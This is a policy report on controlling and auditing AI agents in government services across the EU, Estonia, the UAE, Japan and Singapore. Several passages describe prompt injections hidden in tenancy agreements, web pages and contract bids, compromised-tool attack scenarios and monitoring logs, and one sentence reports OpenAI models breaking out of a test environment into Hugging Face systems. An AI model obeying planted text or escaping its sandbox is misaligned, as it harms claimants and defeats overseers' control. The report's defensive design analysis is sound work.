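General-purpose models are harder to classify because their developers may never have planned for them to decide benefit claims. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) writes that, under the Commission's draft, a company that markets its model for public-sector decisions may not be able to avoid the high-risk class through a clause in its terms of service. If a ministry decides on its own to use a general assistant for a high-risk purpose, Article 25 of the Act gives the ministry the provider's duties.

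A model update can change the risk after the assessment is complete. The EU's classification depends on purpose, so a system that handles disability claims stays in the same class even if a new model makes more mistakes. Australian agencies must review their assessment after a material change in a system's scope, use or operation, and the Digital Transformation Agency advises them to watch for changes by suppliers. American agencies must reassess after a "significant modification", which includes an update that makes earlier tests misleading. An agency can meet these requirements only if it knows about the update and can tell that its earlier tests are no longer valid.

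The strictest rule on updates comes from Britain. CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model from the government's central digital office, forbids "silent updates" in any AI-enabled service. In the highest of its four risk tiers, which includes decisions with legal consequences, a department must halt the service when the supplier changes the model and restart it only after new tests and sign-off by the responsible official. This protects people from an untested model, but halting a benefits service can leave them without money, so the department needs staff or older software that can take over.

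### Closing refusals instead of whole services

The argument for closing the disability decision to agents rests mainly on timing and scale. The claimant loses the money at once, while an appeal takes time. Minimum accuracy standards do not solve this. The British model requires at least 95% accuracy for its top tier, and an agent that only just met that standard could get 5,000 of 100,000 payment reviews wrong.

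There is also a serious argument against closing whole services to AI agents. The European Commission presents its high-risk class as a way to build trust and encourage the use of AI in sensitive areas. A ban would exclude agents that could help claimants, for example by approving applications in minutes instead of weeks. It would also not apply to older software like Robodebt's.

A narrower rule seems easier to defend. An agent could grant a benefit or renew a licence, but only an official could refuse, reduce, stop or reclaim one. Ajman's shopkeepers would get their renewals immediately, and the claimant in the rent example would get her money quickly if her papers were in order. An official would look at the doubtful cases.

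The rule has two weaknesses. If doubtful cases wait months for an official, the delay can do as much harm as a refusal, so the government would need to set a deadline. Wrong approvals can also hurt people when the office later asks for the money back, so the office would have to bear the cost of its agent's mistakes unless the claimant had misled it.

Selecting tax returns for audit does not fit this rule, because the agent neither grants nor refuses anything. A ban would not prevent discriminatory selection, because officials can discriminate without AI. The tax authority could instead publish its audit and error rates for each group.

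## How should shared government systems limit and record what an AI agent does?

To enforce a rule that lets AI agents grant benefits but reserves refusals for officials, a government's shared systems have to identify that a request comes from an agent, check what that agent may do, and keep a record that someone can review later. Most of these systems predate AI agents and were designed for organisations and people. Estonia's data exchange layer, X-Road, already limits and records requests between public bodies, and the Estonian government is now trying to accommodate agents as well.

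### How X-Road handles a request

A benefits office that needs a claimant's address can request it from the population register through X-Road, which carries the request and the reply over the internet. The two bodies exchange the data directly, without a central database in between, and each keeps its own evidence of the exchange.

The office has to join the network before it can send anything. A trusted certification authority verifies the office's identity and issues certificates, which tie a cryptographic key to a named holder. According to the technical specification *X-Road Security Architecture* (2019), each organisation connects through a gateway called a security server. The gateway uses an authentication key to prove to other gateways that the connection is genuine, and the office signs every message with its own signing key.

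When the office sends its question, the gateways check each other's certificates, including whether any have been revoked, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which lists open-source software for public use. They then open an encrypted connection. The register's gateway verifies the signature, so the office cannot later deny having asked, and nobody can alter the question on the way without invalidating the signature. The gateway also checks whether the register has given this office access to this particular service, because joining X-Road does not in itself give an office the right to anyone's data.

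Both gateways log the signed messages. An outside time-stamping authority, approved by the network's operator, then certifies that the records existed at a given moment, according to *How Is the Time-Stamping Service Used in X-Road?* by NIIS, the Nordic institute that develops X-Road. It normally stamps them in batches. If an employee later edited a record, it would no longer match its stamp.

But this evidence can disappear. By default, a gateway deletes archived records after thirty days, so an office that expects to defend a decision a year later must copy them to long-term storage before then. An administrator can stop recording message contents or turn off the message log altogether, which also ends the time-stamping. Outsiders cannot access the log, and NIIS's *X-Road Logs Explained* reported in 2018 that checking it required manual work by an administrator.

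The larger gap for AI is that X-Road authenticates organisations but leaves each organisation's software to authenticate its users. The benefits office can include a caseworker's identity in the request, but the register has to rely on the office to have checked it. If the office replaced the caseworker with an AI agent, X-Road would carry the same signed message, and the register might not detect the change.

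### What citizens can see

Since 2017, anyone with an Estonian electronic ID has been able to log in to the state portal, eesti.ee, and use the Data Tracker to see who has queried their records. The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation that advises governments, presents the tool as a form of prevention. Presumably an official is less likely to look up a neighbour's records if the neighbour can find out.

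The data tracker's coverage depends on database owners, who each have to build their own connection using a protocol the Information System Authority supplies, according to the agency's *Data tracker* page. The University of Tartu's *Tracking personal data usage in Estonian information systems*, a student project proposal, says people also cannot see which fields someone read, whether a system or a particular employee made the query, or the reason for it. The government's promotional site, e-Estonia, says the tool does show the reasons.

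For AI agents, the gap that matters most is that the access log does not distinguish a system from an employee. A woman who finds an entry from the benefits office cannot tell whether a caseworker opened her file or an agent read it along with ten thousand others. Estonia's public logs do not help her either. They show which organisation called which service and how often, as Nortal's *X-Road Insights* demonstrated with six months of data, but not the contents. A researcher could spot a sudden jump in requests after an agency deployed an agent, but could not tell whose records the agent read.

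### What Estonia has added for AI

Estonia has gone furthest in automating the state's own work. Nyman-Metcalf (2026) reports in *Estonia* that public bodies share their open-source AI components in a code repository open to anyone with an Estonian digital ID, and that courts have repeatedly confirmed that automated decisions are lawful. In several of these cases, the authorities argued that automation is a means of exercising state power, not a separate institution.

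The rules for citizens' own agents are still unsettled. In June 2026 Estonian Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan to give agents official digital identities. Under the plan, a person could limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, or making payments up to a set amount, according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026).

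The government then narrowed the plan. By September, ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes* reported that agents would have no personal code of their own and that people would remain responsible for what their agents did. Under the resulting bill, a person can register an additional "agent code" for herself, and a central database will show which agent acts for whom. Companies cannot register agents for now, and each person can register only one. The cabinet approved the bill, which amends the Public Information Act, on 12 November, according to Teige's *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026). The bill's stated purpose is to let services distinguish a person from her agent and to keep the agent's actions safe, controllable and linked to her (Деловые ведомости, *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*, 2026).

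Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital state, sent 11 pages of comments on the draft and called it dangerous in that form. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that registration achieves nothing unless the agent gets a way to log in and sign that is as secure as an Estonian ID card, according to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*. No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline. The minister in charge, Liina Vahtras, replied that the technical work was under way and that the law had to come first so it would not delay the technology. She said registration is voluntary and the state can abandon the scheme with little loss.

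Her reply answers the complaint about cost, but registration is voluntary, and people who already let an agent use their ordinary login have little reason to register the agent. A service therefore cannot treat a missing agent code as proof that a person is present. Estonia is also late in setting up supervision under the EU's AI Act. In November the justice minister said the necessary decisions could come at the start of the next parliament's term, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*.

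### One change of address, step by step

A woman who receives help with her rent moves to a cheaper flat and asks the AI assistant on her phone to tell the government. The assistant has to update the population register. The benefits office then needs the new address and rent to recalculate her payment.

Much of the advice on how to control an AI agent comes from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Some of the same advice appears in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, an opinion piece by McMullen, the head of AmanTrue, which sells security software for agents.

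**Identity.** The assistant needs an identity separate from the woman's. The Five Eyes agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and keeping a trusted list of agents and their roles. The population register would reject any agent or key that is not on the list.

**Delegated authority.** The woman logs in to the state portal with her own digital ID and signs a permission. For this errand it could be short:

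- The agent may submit one change of address to the population register.
- It may send the new rent to the benefits office and read the acknowledgement.
- It may not change her bank details or end a claim.
- The permission lapses after seven days, or earlier if the agent has finished.

The Information System Authority's *General privacy policy of the Eesti app mobile application* describes an existing Estonian service that lets people grant access to their personal data in national databases. To change a record, an AI agent would need permission to act as well as permission to read.

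The register compares every request with the permission, not only the first one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a fictional company whose customer-support agent checks its access rights only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, uses the stored approval to reach account functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking each request would have stopped the attack much earlier. The check should run in ordinary software outside the AI model, because a clever message may cause a model to ignore a rule but cannot change whether a request matches a signed permission.

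Shared systems should release only the facts each recipient needs. The benefits office needs the new address, the moving date and the rent, while the assistant needs only confirmation that the register accepted the change. McMullen writes that most decisions "need one fact, not the whole file". X-Road cannot guarantee this, because the owner of each service decides what the service returns. If the register offers only full records, the office will get a full record, even if the connection is secure.

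For each action, the register's audit log records the agent, the woman, the permission, the old and new address, the time and the result. The agent must not be able to write to this log, and the Five Eyes agencies recommend holding any request to delete log records until a person approves it. Each public body also needs its own records. Services Australia did not learn of the June 2026 intrusion into its Medicare statistics portal until September, when OpenAI told it.

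The agencies warn that records of an agent's long reasoning can be so large and repetitive that investigators struggle to find anything useful in them. The few fields listed above would settle most disputes about an address, and the office could store the rest separately.

**Withdrawal.** If the woman changes her mind, she should be able to cancel the permission in one place, and every service should refuse the agent from that moment. X-Road's operator can already block an organisation or a gateway centrally, but gateways store recent certificate checks for a while so that the network can keep running if the checking service fails. With the same design for agents, a cancelled permission could still work until the stored check expired, and an agent can send many requests in that time. A register could accept a stored check when an agent only reads data, but require a live check before the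 agent changes anything.

**Reversal.** Suppose the assistant entered flat 12 instead of flat 21. The register should add a correction and keep the wrong entry in its history, so that staff can later see why a letter went to flat 12. It also has to notify every office that received the wrong address, which it can do only if the log shows where the address went. A delay is more useful than a correction when the consequences are permanent, such as a neighbour reading a letter about the woman's health. The benefits office could text her and wait three days before it writes to the new address.

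**Handover to an official.** A cheaper flat may mean a smaller benefit, and if only an official can reduce a benefit, the automated part ends here. The caseworker should receive the tenancy agreement, the log entries and the proposed calculation, so that the woman does not have to explain her case again. The agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default, and that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. In Britain, CDDO's reference model also requires that a named person can pause, override or roll back any AI component in use. If the office keeps paying the old amount while the case waits, it may overpay her, and reclaiming the money would be hard to justify if she reported her move on time.

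### Why lending an agent a login defeats these limits

Giving the assistant a password is easier than setting up limited, recorded access, and the United States will soon face that temptation on a large scale. America.gov opened on 29 September 2026 as the single entry point to federal services. So far it mainly answers questions and provides links, and it does not require an account. The next phase adds sign-in through Login.gov, the government's common login. FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* reports that online passport applications should begin rolling out in December 2026 and reach the "vast majority of Americans" by the end of 2027.

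Amy Gleason, the administrator of the U.S. DOGE Service, a federal technology unit, said in November that America.gov should later carry out work for its users and show their progress on a dashboard, according to MeriTalk. After months of failing to recover wrongly withheld taxes from the District of Columbia, she had given the task to an AI agent. The agent discovered that the city was waiting for a utility bill, requested the bill, uploaded it and followed up by phone. Gleason did not yet know whether the refund would arrive.

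The experiment shows why people will want such agents. Gleason also wondered how users could limit an agent's authority, revoke its access and keep track of the tools they had authorised. She observed that an agent with a person's login can have the same access as that person, even if they want help with only a few tasks.

In the address example, nearly every step fails if the agent borrows the woman's login. The agent has no identity of its own in the register, which identifies only her. It passes every permission check because she is entitled to do everything on her account, including changing her bank details. It can also read her whole file. The log records any mistake as hers, which leaves her little evidence if she disputes it. To withdraw the agent's access, she has to change her password and make sure the agent is logged out.

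Stronger login methods offer limited help because they mostly protect the start of a session. ERR News mentions an Estonian e-resident, a foreigner with an Estonian digital ID, who uses Claude to deal with the tax board and manage bank accounts. He only occasionally has to enter codes in Smart-ID, a login app.

Giving agents a better official way to connect seems more promising than banning password sharing, which would be difficult to enforce because portals often cannot identify who is clicking. OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you allow an app to read your calendar, already lets people grant partial access without sharing a password, and the Five Eyes agencies list it among the frameworks to use. Government services would have to offer connections that accept these permissions. Gleason said agencies now have to decide whether to invest in their own websites, in connections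 for other systems, or in both.

Shared login systems can record more than an audit log of AI agents needs. Biometric Update's *America.gov launches with privacy pledge as Login.gov code raises tracking questions* found that Login.gov's developers had added a browser identifier for a design experiment. The identifier has a 20-year lifetime, feeds into usage statistics, and can exist before a visitor signs in. An agent audit log should record actions taken under a permission and leave out people who are only looking at a page.

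### Text planted in documents

A landlord could hide a prompt injection in the tenancy agreement that the assistant reads. Filters can catch some injections, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that input controls only partly reduce the risk. A sensible design therefore limits what injections can achieve when some get through.

One option is to separate reading from acting. A reading agent extracts the address, moving date and rent from the rental agreement but cannot change anything. Ordinary software then checks that the address exists and that the rent is a number within a plausible range. A second agent receives only those three values, not the document, and submits the form.

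If planted text leads the assistant to request a change to the woman's bank account, the benefits office refuses because the narrow permission does not cover it. A false but plausible rent would still pass all these checks, so the portal itself should show her the final values and ask her to confirm them with her digital ID. A summary from the assistant would not be enough, since the planted text may have misled the assistant too.

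The government's own agents are a more valuable target because they handle thousands of people's files. In another scenario from the Five Eyes guidance, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have taken these actions. A benefits office can reduce this risk by giving its agent access to one claimant's file at a time and cancelling that access when the case closes. CDDO's model requires tests with planted text before an AI system may help decide who is eligible for a benefit.

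### What exists and what is still a draft

The Five Eyes agencies published their guidance on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), the American co-author. The guidance's most restrictive recommendation is that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that excludes the change of address, which involves personal data and can alter someone's income. It is also hard to reconcile with the American plan to bring Medicare enrolment to a portal that will eventually act for its users.

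By July, the Australian advice sounded more open to expansion. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and extend an agent's autonomy and access as their confidence grew. It also advised them to have a way to interrupt or halt an agent. Under the guidance, each organisation judges when its confidence is high enough.

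The guidance fits a citizen's own agent less well than an office's. An office can test its agent, monitor its internal steps and require proof that it is running unmodified code. When a citizen's agent belongs to a company, the population register receives only the agent's requests. The register can still require an identity, a permission and a log entry for each one.

The agencies also ask whether an agent is needed, since simplifying or removing a repetitive process may carry less risk. If the population register passed new addresses to the benefits office automatically, the woman would only have to fill in one short form.

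The agencies describe the technical standards relevant to these recommendations as immature and say that many tests of agent security give different results after small changes in wording. In the United States, the federal standards institute, NIST, began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to IntelliBrain (2026), a technology blog, it covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on how agents prove their identity and authority. Two company-designed protocols, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent-to-Agent, already specify how agents connect to tools and to each other. A government would still have to decide whom it trusts to confirm that a particular person authorised a particular agent.

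The table compares what Estonia already runs with what an agent would need. It omits reversal, handover and the release of single facts, which depend mostly on each office's own software and procedures.

| Part | In use in Estonia | Still missing or in draft |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Certificates for organisations and their gateways | The agent code, which has a bill but no technical design |
| Delegated authority | Consent to share personal data | Limits on an agent's tasks, spending and time |
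| Permission check | The organisation's right to use each service | The agent's own permission, at every request |
| Audit log | Signed and time-stamped messages, and the Data Tracker | Entries that distinguish a person from her agent |
| Withdrawal | Central blocking of organisations and gateways | One place where a person can cancel an agent's access everywhere |

Public bodies can control their own agents without waiting for international standards. X-Road lets an organisation register separate subsystems, and the operator can block one without affecting the others. A benefits office could give its agent its own subsystem, with access to fewer services than its caseworkers have. Staff at the population register would then be able to see which requests came from the agent, and the operator could block it without interrupting the caseworkers' access.

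## What rules have the United Arab Emirates, Japan and Singapore set for AI agents?

The United Arab Emirates, Japan and Singapore have all issued rules or advice for AI agents, although the technical standards are not yet mature. The UAE first set an adoption target and now requires every federal agent to connect to a central monitoring system. Japan built a platform for its own officials and wrote a standard for the people who use and run it. Singapore published detailed, voluntary advice for any organisation that deploys agents, in business or government.

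### The UAE's target and first agents

In April 2026, Sheikh Mohammed set a target of using AI agents in half of government services within two years. In May, the UAE Cabinet approved a framework that gives each ministry and federal body a role in meeting that target, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Each must form a team under its minister or head to start the move to agents, set targets and choose indicators to evaluate the results. The Cabinet also approved a first list of services to convert and a plan to train 80,000 federal employees.

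The teams therefore help choose the measures of their own success. An indicator such as the number of requests completed would make an agent look successful even if many of its results were wrong, unless another indicator counted corrections and complaints.

The first four agents, launched on 20 May, are more modest than the target. The National, an Emirati newspaper, describes a procurement agent that helps purchasing teams, a tax agent that helps verify and review data for audits, a "customer happiness" agent that finds information for service staff, and a technical support agent that manages IT services. All four work mainly for government employees, so most of their mistakes would reach an employee before a resident.

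The technical support agent may be an exception. Software that manages IT services often needs accounts with broad permissions, and a mistake made with one of these accounts could interrupt services for thousands of people.

### The control tower

Al Olama said at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dubai on 14 October that the control tower for logging federal agents' actions already exists. It also records each "specific thought", Gulf News reported. AI systems and people audit the agents to check that none exceeds its authority. A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of why it acted, so the logged actions are better evidence than the logged "thoughts".

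A central log could help an auditor follow an error from one ministry's agent to another's, which is difficult when each ministry keeps its own records. But a log mostly helps after the event, and neither Gulf News nor the state news agency, WAM (2026), reports that the tower can stop an agent mid-task. Al Olama compared the permissions proposed for agents with those in banks, where one employee enters a payment and another approves it before the money moves.

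Two other shared systems are at an earlier stage. The government has begun to develop FedAI, a common platform on which federal bodies would build and run agents. It also plans a National AI Gateway to give them secure access to commercial models, and to open-source models on nationally controlled infrastructure. A common platform could connect each new agent to the control tower automatically. Without one, the rule works only if ministries connect every agent they buy or build, because the tower cannot log unconnected agents.

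It is uncertain whether the UAE has a rule that the institution deploying an agent is responsible for any harm. Gulf News attributes the rule to Al Olama, but WAM attributes almost the same words, from the same panel, to Mark-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon's digital minister. If WAM is right, the clearest statement on liability from that session was not Emirati policy.

### The August design guide

In August the UAE's National Committee for Agentic Artificial Intelligence issued a guide for designing services around agents. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026) gives its main principles.

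Suppose a father asks a government assistant for a copy of his daughter's birth certificate. The assistant should use information the government already holds instead of asking him for it again. It should explain the steps, get his approval before acting, and tell him what it has done and what still needs his attention. If the hospital spelled the girl's name differently, the assistant should pass the case to an employee with the full request and the completed steps, so the father does not have to start again. He should also be able to object to the result or correct it.

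"Approval before any action" could mean one approval for the whole plan or a new one at every step. If the father has to approve every step, he may start clicking without reading. A single approval is easier, but the agent may later have to change the steps he accepted. A workable compromise would be for him to approve the plan once and for the agent to ask again before any payment, or if it needs information from an office he has not been told about.

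Aben Pagar, who heads digital risk consulting at Konexo, said governance frameworks in the Gulf are often stronger as policy than in daily practice, according to Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability*. He wants each AI system to have a named owner responsible for its performance, risks and compliance throughout its life. Al Olama described the control tower after Pagar made these remarks, and it addresses part of his criticism. But a minister's remarks on a conference panel are weak evidence of how well the tower works.

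### Japan's Gennai platform

Japan's Digital Agency built Gennai, a government AI, in-house, and about 1,200 of its staff began testing it in May 2025. In May 2026 the agency opened it to about 100,000 officials, with a goal of reaching about 180,000, according to its *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project for "Government AI GENAI"*. The pilot covers 39 government bodies, and 180,000 people would be more than half of Japan's 290,000 regular national civil servants, as 福澤 (2026) reported in *18万人の政府職員で国産AIを使って・育てる デジ庁の行政AI「源内」は最終実証フェーズへ*.

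Gennai has about 40 apps for tasks such as translation, transcription and legal research. Officials used to write a separate prompt for each task. Now they can upload a meeting's audio, and an agent prepares the minutes and translates them, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Digital Agency Adds AI Agent to "Gennai" Govt Platform*. Digital minister Furukawa Toshiharu said officials need agents because much government work is specialised and involves large amounts of material, Jiji Press reported in Japanese.

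The agency announced two tools on 20 October. Agent Chat, which ministries are adopting in stages, carries out several tasks from one instruction and can produce finished documents. GENAI Workbench, which was due around December, handles longer jobs and lets officials who cannot program build a trial web app by describing it. Mynavi News reports that the agency compares them with Anthropic's Claude Cowork and Claude Code.

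Officials will also be able to share "skills" through a planned library. A skill is a package of instructions for an agent, including the steps of a task, decision criteria, reference documents, and what to do in unusual cases. Jiji Press gives the example of a skill for drafting ministers' answers in parliament, which includes a veteran official's observation that a certain member tends to ask about data. Officials in any ministry could download a skill and adapt it.

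The library could preserve knowledge that ministries now lose when people retire or change posts. It could also spread errors, because every office that downloads a skill with an outdated criterion will apply the same wrong test until somebody notices. The library would therefore need to record who maintains each skill and which offices use it, so that a correction reaches all of them.

Not all of the 180,000 people with access necessarily use agents. According to 日本時事新聞's *政府職員が自らAIエージェントを試作 デジタル庁が初のワークショップ、27組織34人参加* (2026), 34 officials from 27 organisations signed up for the agency's first workshop on building agents, on 17 November, with about 20 advisers from 11 AI companies to help them. The Digital Agency is testing Gennai's costs and the models' performance until March 2027 and will then consider full operation.

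### The duties in Japan's standard

The Digital Agency published its 53-page standard on the day it announced the agent tools. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, helped write it. The standard divides the work among users, administrators and developers. Users must check the AI's output, make the decision themselves, and watch for malicious instructions in the pages and documents that an agent reads. Administrators in each ministry track use and cost, and must put safety measures in place. Developers must separate permissions, keep an audit trail, control changes to the software, and deal with security weaknesses.

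An official might ask an agent to compare childcare rules on 40 city websites, and a hidden instruction on one page could change that city's figure in the agent's table. Separate permissions cannot prevent this, so she has to catch the error by checking the sources. The audit trail should show which pages the agent opened, so that an investigator can find the one with the hidden instruction.

Someone who opens all 40 websites herself to check the figures loses much of the agent's benefit. She could check the figures that matter most and a random sample of the others. Checking would be much faster if the agent linked every figure to the exact passage it came from.

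Officials who write skills do not fit neatly into any of the three groups, because they are users but other ministries may rely on their work as if it were software.

### Japan's rules for ministries

Japan's government-wide guideline DS-920 covers generative AI from planning and purchase to daily use and the response to problems. The Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026) is labelled "Normative", so ministries have to follow it when they build and manage government information systems. The June 2026 revision added procedures for high-risk projects and strengthened oversight (CADE, *Japan updates government guidelines for generative AI procurement and use*). The revision took effect on 1 September (Hamamoto, 2026, *Reading DS-920, Japan's Government Guideline for Procuring Generative AI*).

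DS-920 also provides for chief AI officers and an advisory board. In March 2026 the board discussed an overview of the ministries' regular reports on their generative AI systems. It published a summary of the meeting but withheld some of the papers, including draft advice on terms of use for AI systems that serve the public, according to the minutes in デジタル庁's *第3回 先進的AI利活用アドバイザリーボード* (2026). The agency says it withholds papers to allow frank discussion, which is a reasonable justification for a draft but a weaker one once ministries start to use the advice.

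Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, asks companies to use AI actively and manage its risks but contains no penalties, according to Mynavi News' *AI時代の競争力を支えるデータガバナンス*. An official who ignores the Gennai standard would presumably face ordinary workplace discipline.

Japan is unusually open with its software. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI* shows that the agency released an open-source version of Gennai in April 2026. Version 2.0, planned for about February 2027, should include Agent Chat and the Workbench under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, even commercially. The agency hopes local governments and companies will adopt the software, and also offers them the standard as a reference.

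Outside researchers can use the code to check how Gennai separates permissions and what it records, but not how a particular ministry set up its copy, which files its agents can reach, or whether anyone reads the logs. A town that installs the software would also need people to do the administrator's job, and a small town may not have them.

### Singapore's four areas

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital economy, first published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January. The current version, 1.5, was released on 20 May and updated on 5 June after comments from more than 60 companies. In *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, the law firm CMS called the framework the first of its kind in the world and described it as a best-practice guide. The framework has four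 areas.

**Limiting the risk in advance.** IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things an agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how freely the agent can decide how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. A benefits agent that can choose its own research method but cannot change any record has high autonomy and a small action-space. An agent that follows a strict script but can release payments has low autonomy and a large action-space, and one error in the script could be expensive.

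IMDA describes four levels of human involvement:

1. The agent proposes each action, and a person reviews and approves it.
2. The agent and a person work together, and the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as writing to a database.
3. The agent works alone but needs approval at critical steps or after a failure.
4. The agent works without approval, and people may audit its actions afterwards.

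Sheikh Mohammed promised agents that act without human intervention, which is the fourth level. Japan's requirement to check the output and approve important operations corresponds roughly to the second or third level.

Organisations should also consider whether they can undo an agent's actions, how complex the system is and whether it depends on outside suppliers. Apolitical, a learning network for public servants, explains in its account of the framework that an agent should never have more permissions than the person it acts for. In a benefits office, an agent working for a trainee could open only the files the trainee can open. This rule does little to restrict an agent acting for a senior manager with access to everything, so agents also need limits that match their tasks.

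Limits are harder to set for a "computer use" agent because it operates a browser and clicks as a person would. IMDA notes that such an agent does not depend on specially defined tools. The organisation therefore has no short list of functions to switch off.

Organisations should assign responsibility among their teams and suppliers, and require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. IMDA admits that people cannot continuously watch every agent's work at scale. Version 1.5 recommends that organisations monitor how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, because an approval given in two seconds may not be a real check.

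Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) says organisations should test before launch whether an agent completes the whole task correctly, follows the organisation's policies and uses its tools properly. They should then introduce the agent gradually and continue to monitor it. IMDA also distinguishes controls built into the system's structure or fixed rules from controls that exist only in the prompt, which an agent may ignore.

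AI agents can act unsafely even when no one is attacking them. In a 2026 test by the Singaporean and South Korean AI safety institutes, three agents worked on 12 tasks with nothing malicious in them, and none handled every scenario safely, according to Mynavi News. Some agents opened information they did not need or disclosed it to the wrong people. A test that only measures whether the agent finished the job would miss both faults.

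**Helping the people who use agents.** An organisation should tell users what an agent can do, what data it can reach and what they remain responsible for. IMDA also warns that employees can lose their "tradecraft", or skill at a task, when they stop doing it themselves. If an agent fails after two years, the office may have nobody left who can process a claim by hand. Regular practice without the agent would take up some of the time it saves, but staff could then keep processing claims if it failed.

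### What binds Singapore's own public bodies

The framework is voluntary. It addresses any organisation that wants to deploy agents, and a ministry is as free as a bank to adopt only parts of it. Some public bodies are trying out its advice. IMDA worked with government agencies on the framework, and one of its case studies covers how Google and the Singapore government tested computer use agents.

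The Government Technology Agency, which builds much of Singapore's digital government, has its own Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. IMDA refers to it for sample controls, but that does not make it binding on other agencies. Singapore's Public Sector (Governance) Act 2018 makes it an offence for officials to disclose government data without authorisation, but it was written for people and does not tell a ministry what to test before launching an agent.

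IMDA revised its voluntary framework within four months, which would be difficult with a law. Companies may also describe their failures more openly to an adviser than to an enforcer. But people claiming a public benefit cannot choose another provider if the agency ignores the framework. A government could keep the framework voluntary for companies but require its own ministries to follow the parts on approval, testing and logging.

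### Comparing the three

The table shows the position in early December 2026. Japan's entries combine the Gennai standard with DS-920.

| | UAE | Japan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Federal bodies | Ministries and the users, administrators and developers of Gennai | Nobody, but any organisation may adopt the framework |
| Checks before launch | Risk mapping of services, with no testing rule reported | Procedures for high-risk projects | Recommended tests of accuracy, policy compliance and tool use |
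| What is logged | Every action and "thought", in one place | An audit trail, as well as use and cost | Recommended records of actions, decisions and interactions |
| Who audits | AI systems and people | Administrators monitor use, and an advisory board sees an overview of ministries' reports | The organisation itself |
| Public documents | Mainly announcements and ministers' remarks | The standard, DS-920 and the platform's earlier code, but not all board papers | The full framework |
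| Penalty for a breach | None reported | None in the AI Promotion Act | None in the framework |
| In operation | Four agents and, according to Al Olama, the control tower | Agent Chat, in stages | Version 1.5 of the framework |
| Announced or in development | Agents in half of services and operations, FedAI, the gateway | The Workbench (due around December), the skills library, open-source version 2.0 | Guidance on testing agents |

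The UAE has the strictest logging rule but has published few details. Singapore has published extensive advice but no binding requirements. Japan has public documents and binding duties, although its standard for agents is less than two months old and the agency has not yet published evidence of how well officials follow it.

All three approaches concentrate on what an agent is allowed to do, which leaves the harder problem of an agent being manipulated while it does an authorised task. Suppose a ministry asks an agent to rank bids for a school meals contract, and one bidder has hidden a line in its proposal telling the AI to put it first. An Emirati auditor who looks only for agents that exceed their authority would find nothing wrong, because the ministry authorised the ranking. A Japanese official should notice the line if she rereads the bids, but not if she only checks that the table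 looks complete. Singapore's advice on testing would help if the ministry followed it and included planted instructions in its tests.

Such tests are necessary because the trick still works on current models. In another 2026 study cited by Mynavi News, five leading models carried out malicious instructions in between 10.7% and 29.6% of cases. A ministry could also rerun the ranking using only each bidder's prices and required facts, without the free text. If one company falls from first to sixth, an official should read its proposal before anyone signs the contract.

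## Does human review catch an AI system's mistakes?

Most AI rules rely on an official to review the output before it takes effect, as Japan's standard for Gennai does. Human review means that a person checks an AI system's output or planned action, before or after it takes effect. It catches some of the AI's mistakes, but reviewers missed most of them in the experiments closest to government work.

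One argument for human review is that software applies the same method to every case, which helps consistency but can hurt people whose situations its builders did not foresee. An official may notice, for example, that a claimant's payslips stop in March because her employer went bankrupt. Review also means that someone can explain the decision and answer for it. The EU's AI Act relies on this kind of review. Under Article 14, according to *Better together*, a legal article on the Act, the people overseeing high-risk systems are expected to understand and respond to anomalies in the output, possibly including unfair results.

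Human review sometimes catches an AI system's mistakes. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 people involved with AI in British public services. One described a social worker who had Microsoft's Copilot summarise an assessment and found that the summary said something completely different. The interviewee said the person being assessed might have received the wrong care plan if the social worker had not read the summary.

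### Green's criticism

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, found little evidence that any of these rules protects people. An office can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody click "approve". Officials with real discretion often use it badly. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. None of the policies that ask for meaningful input defines what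 counts as meaningful.

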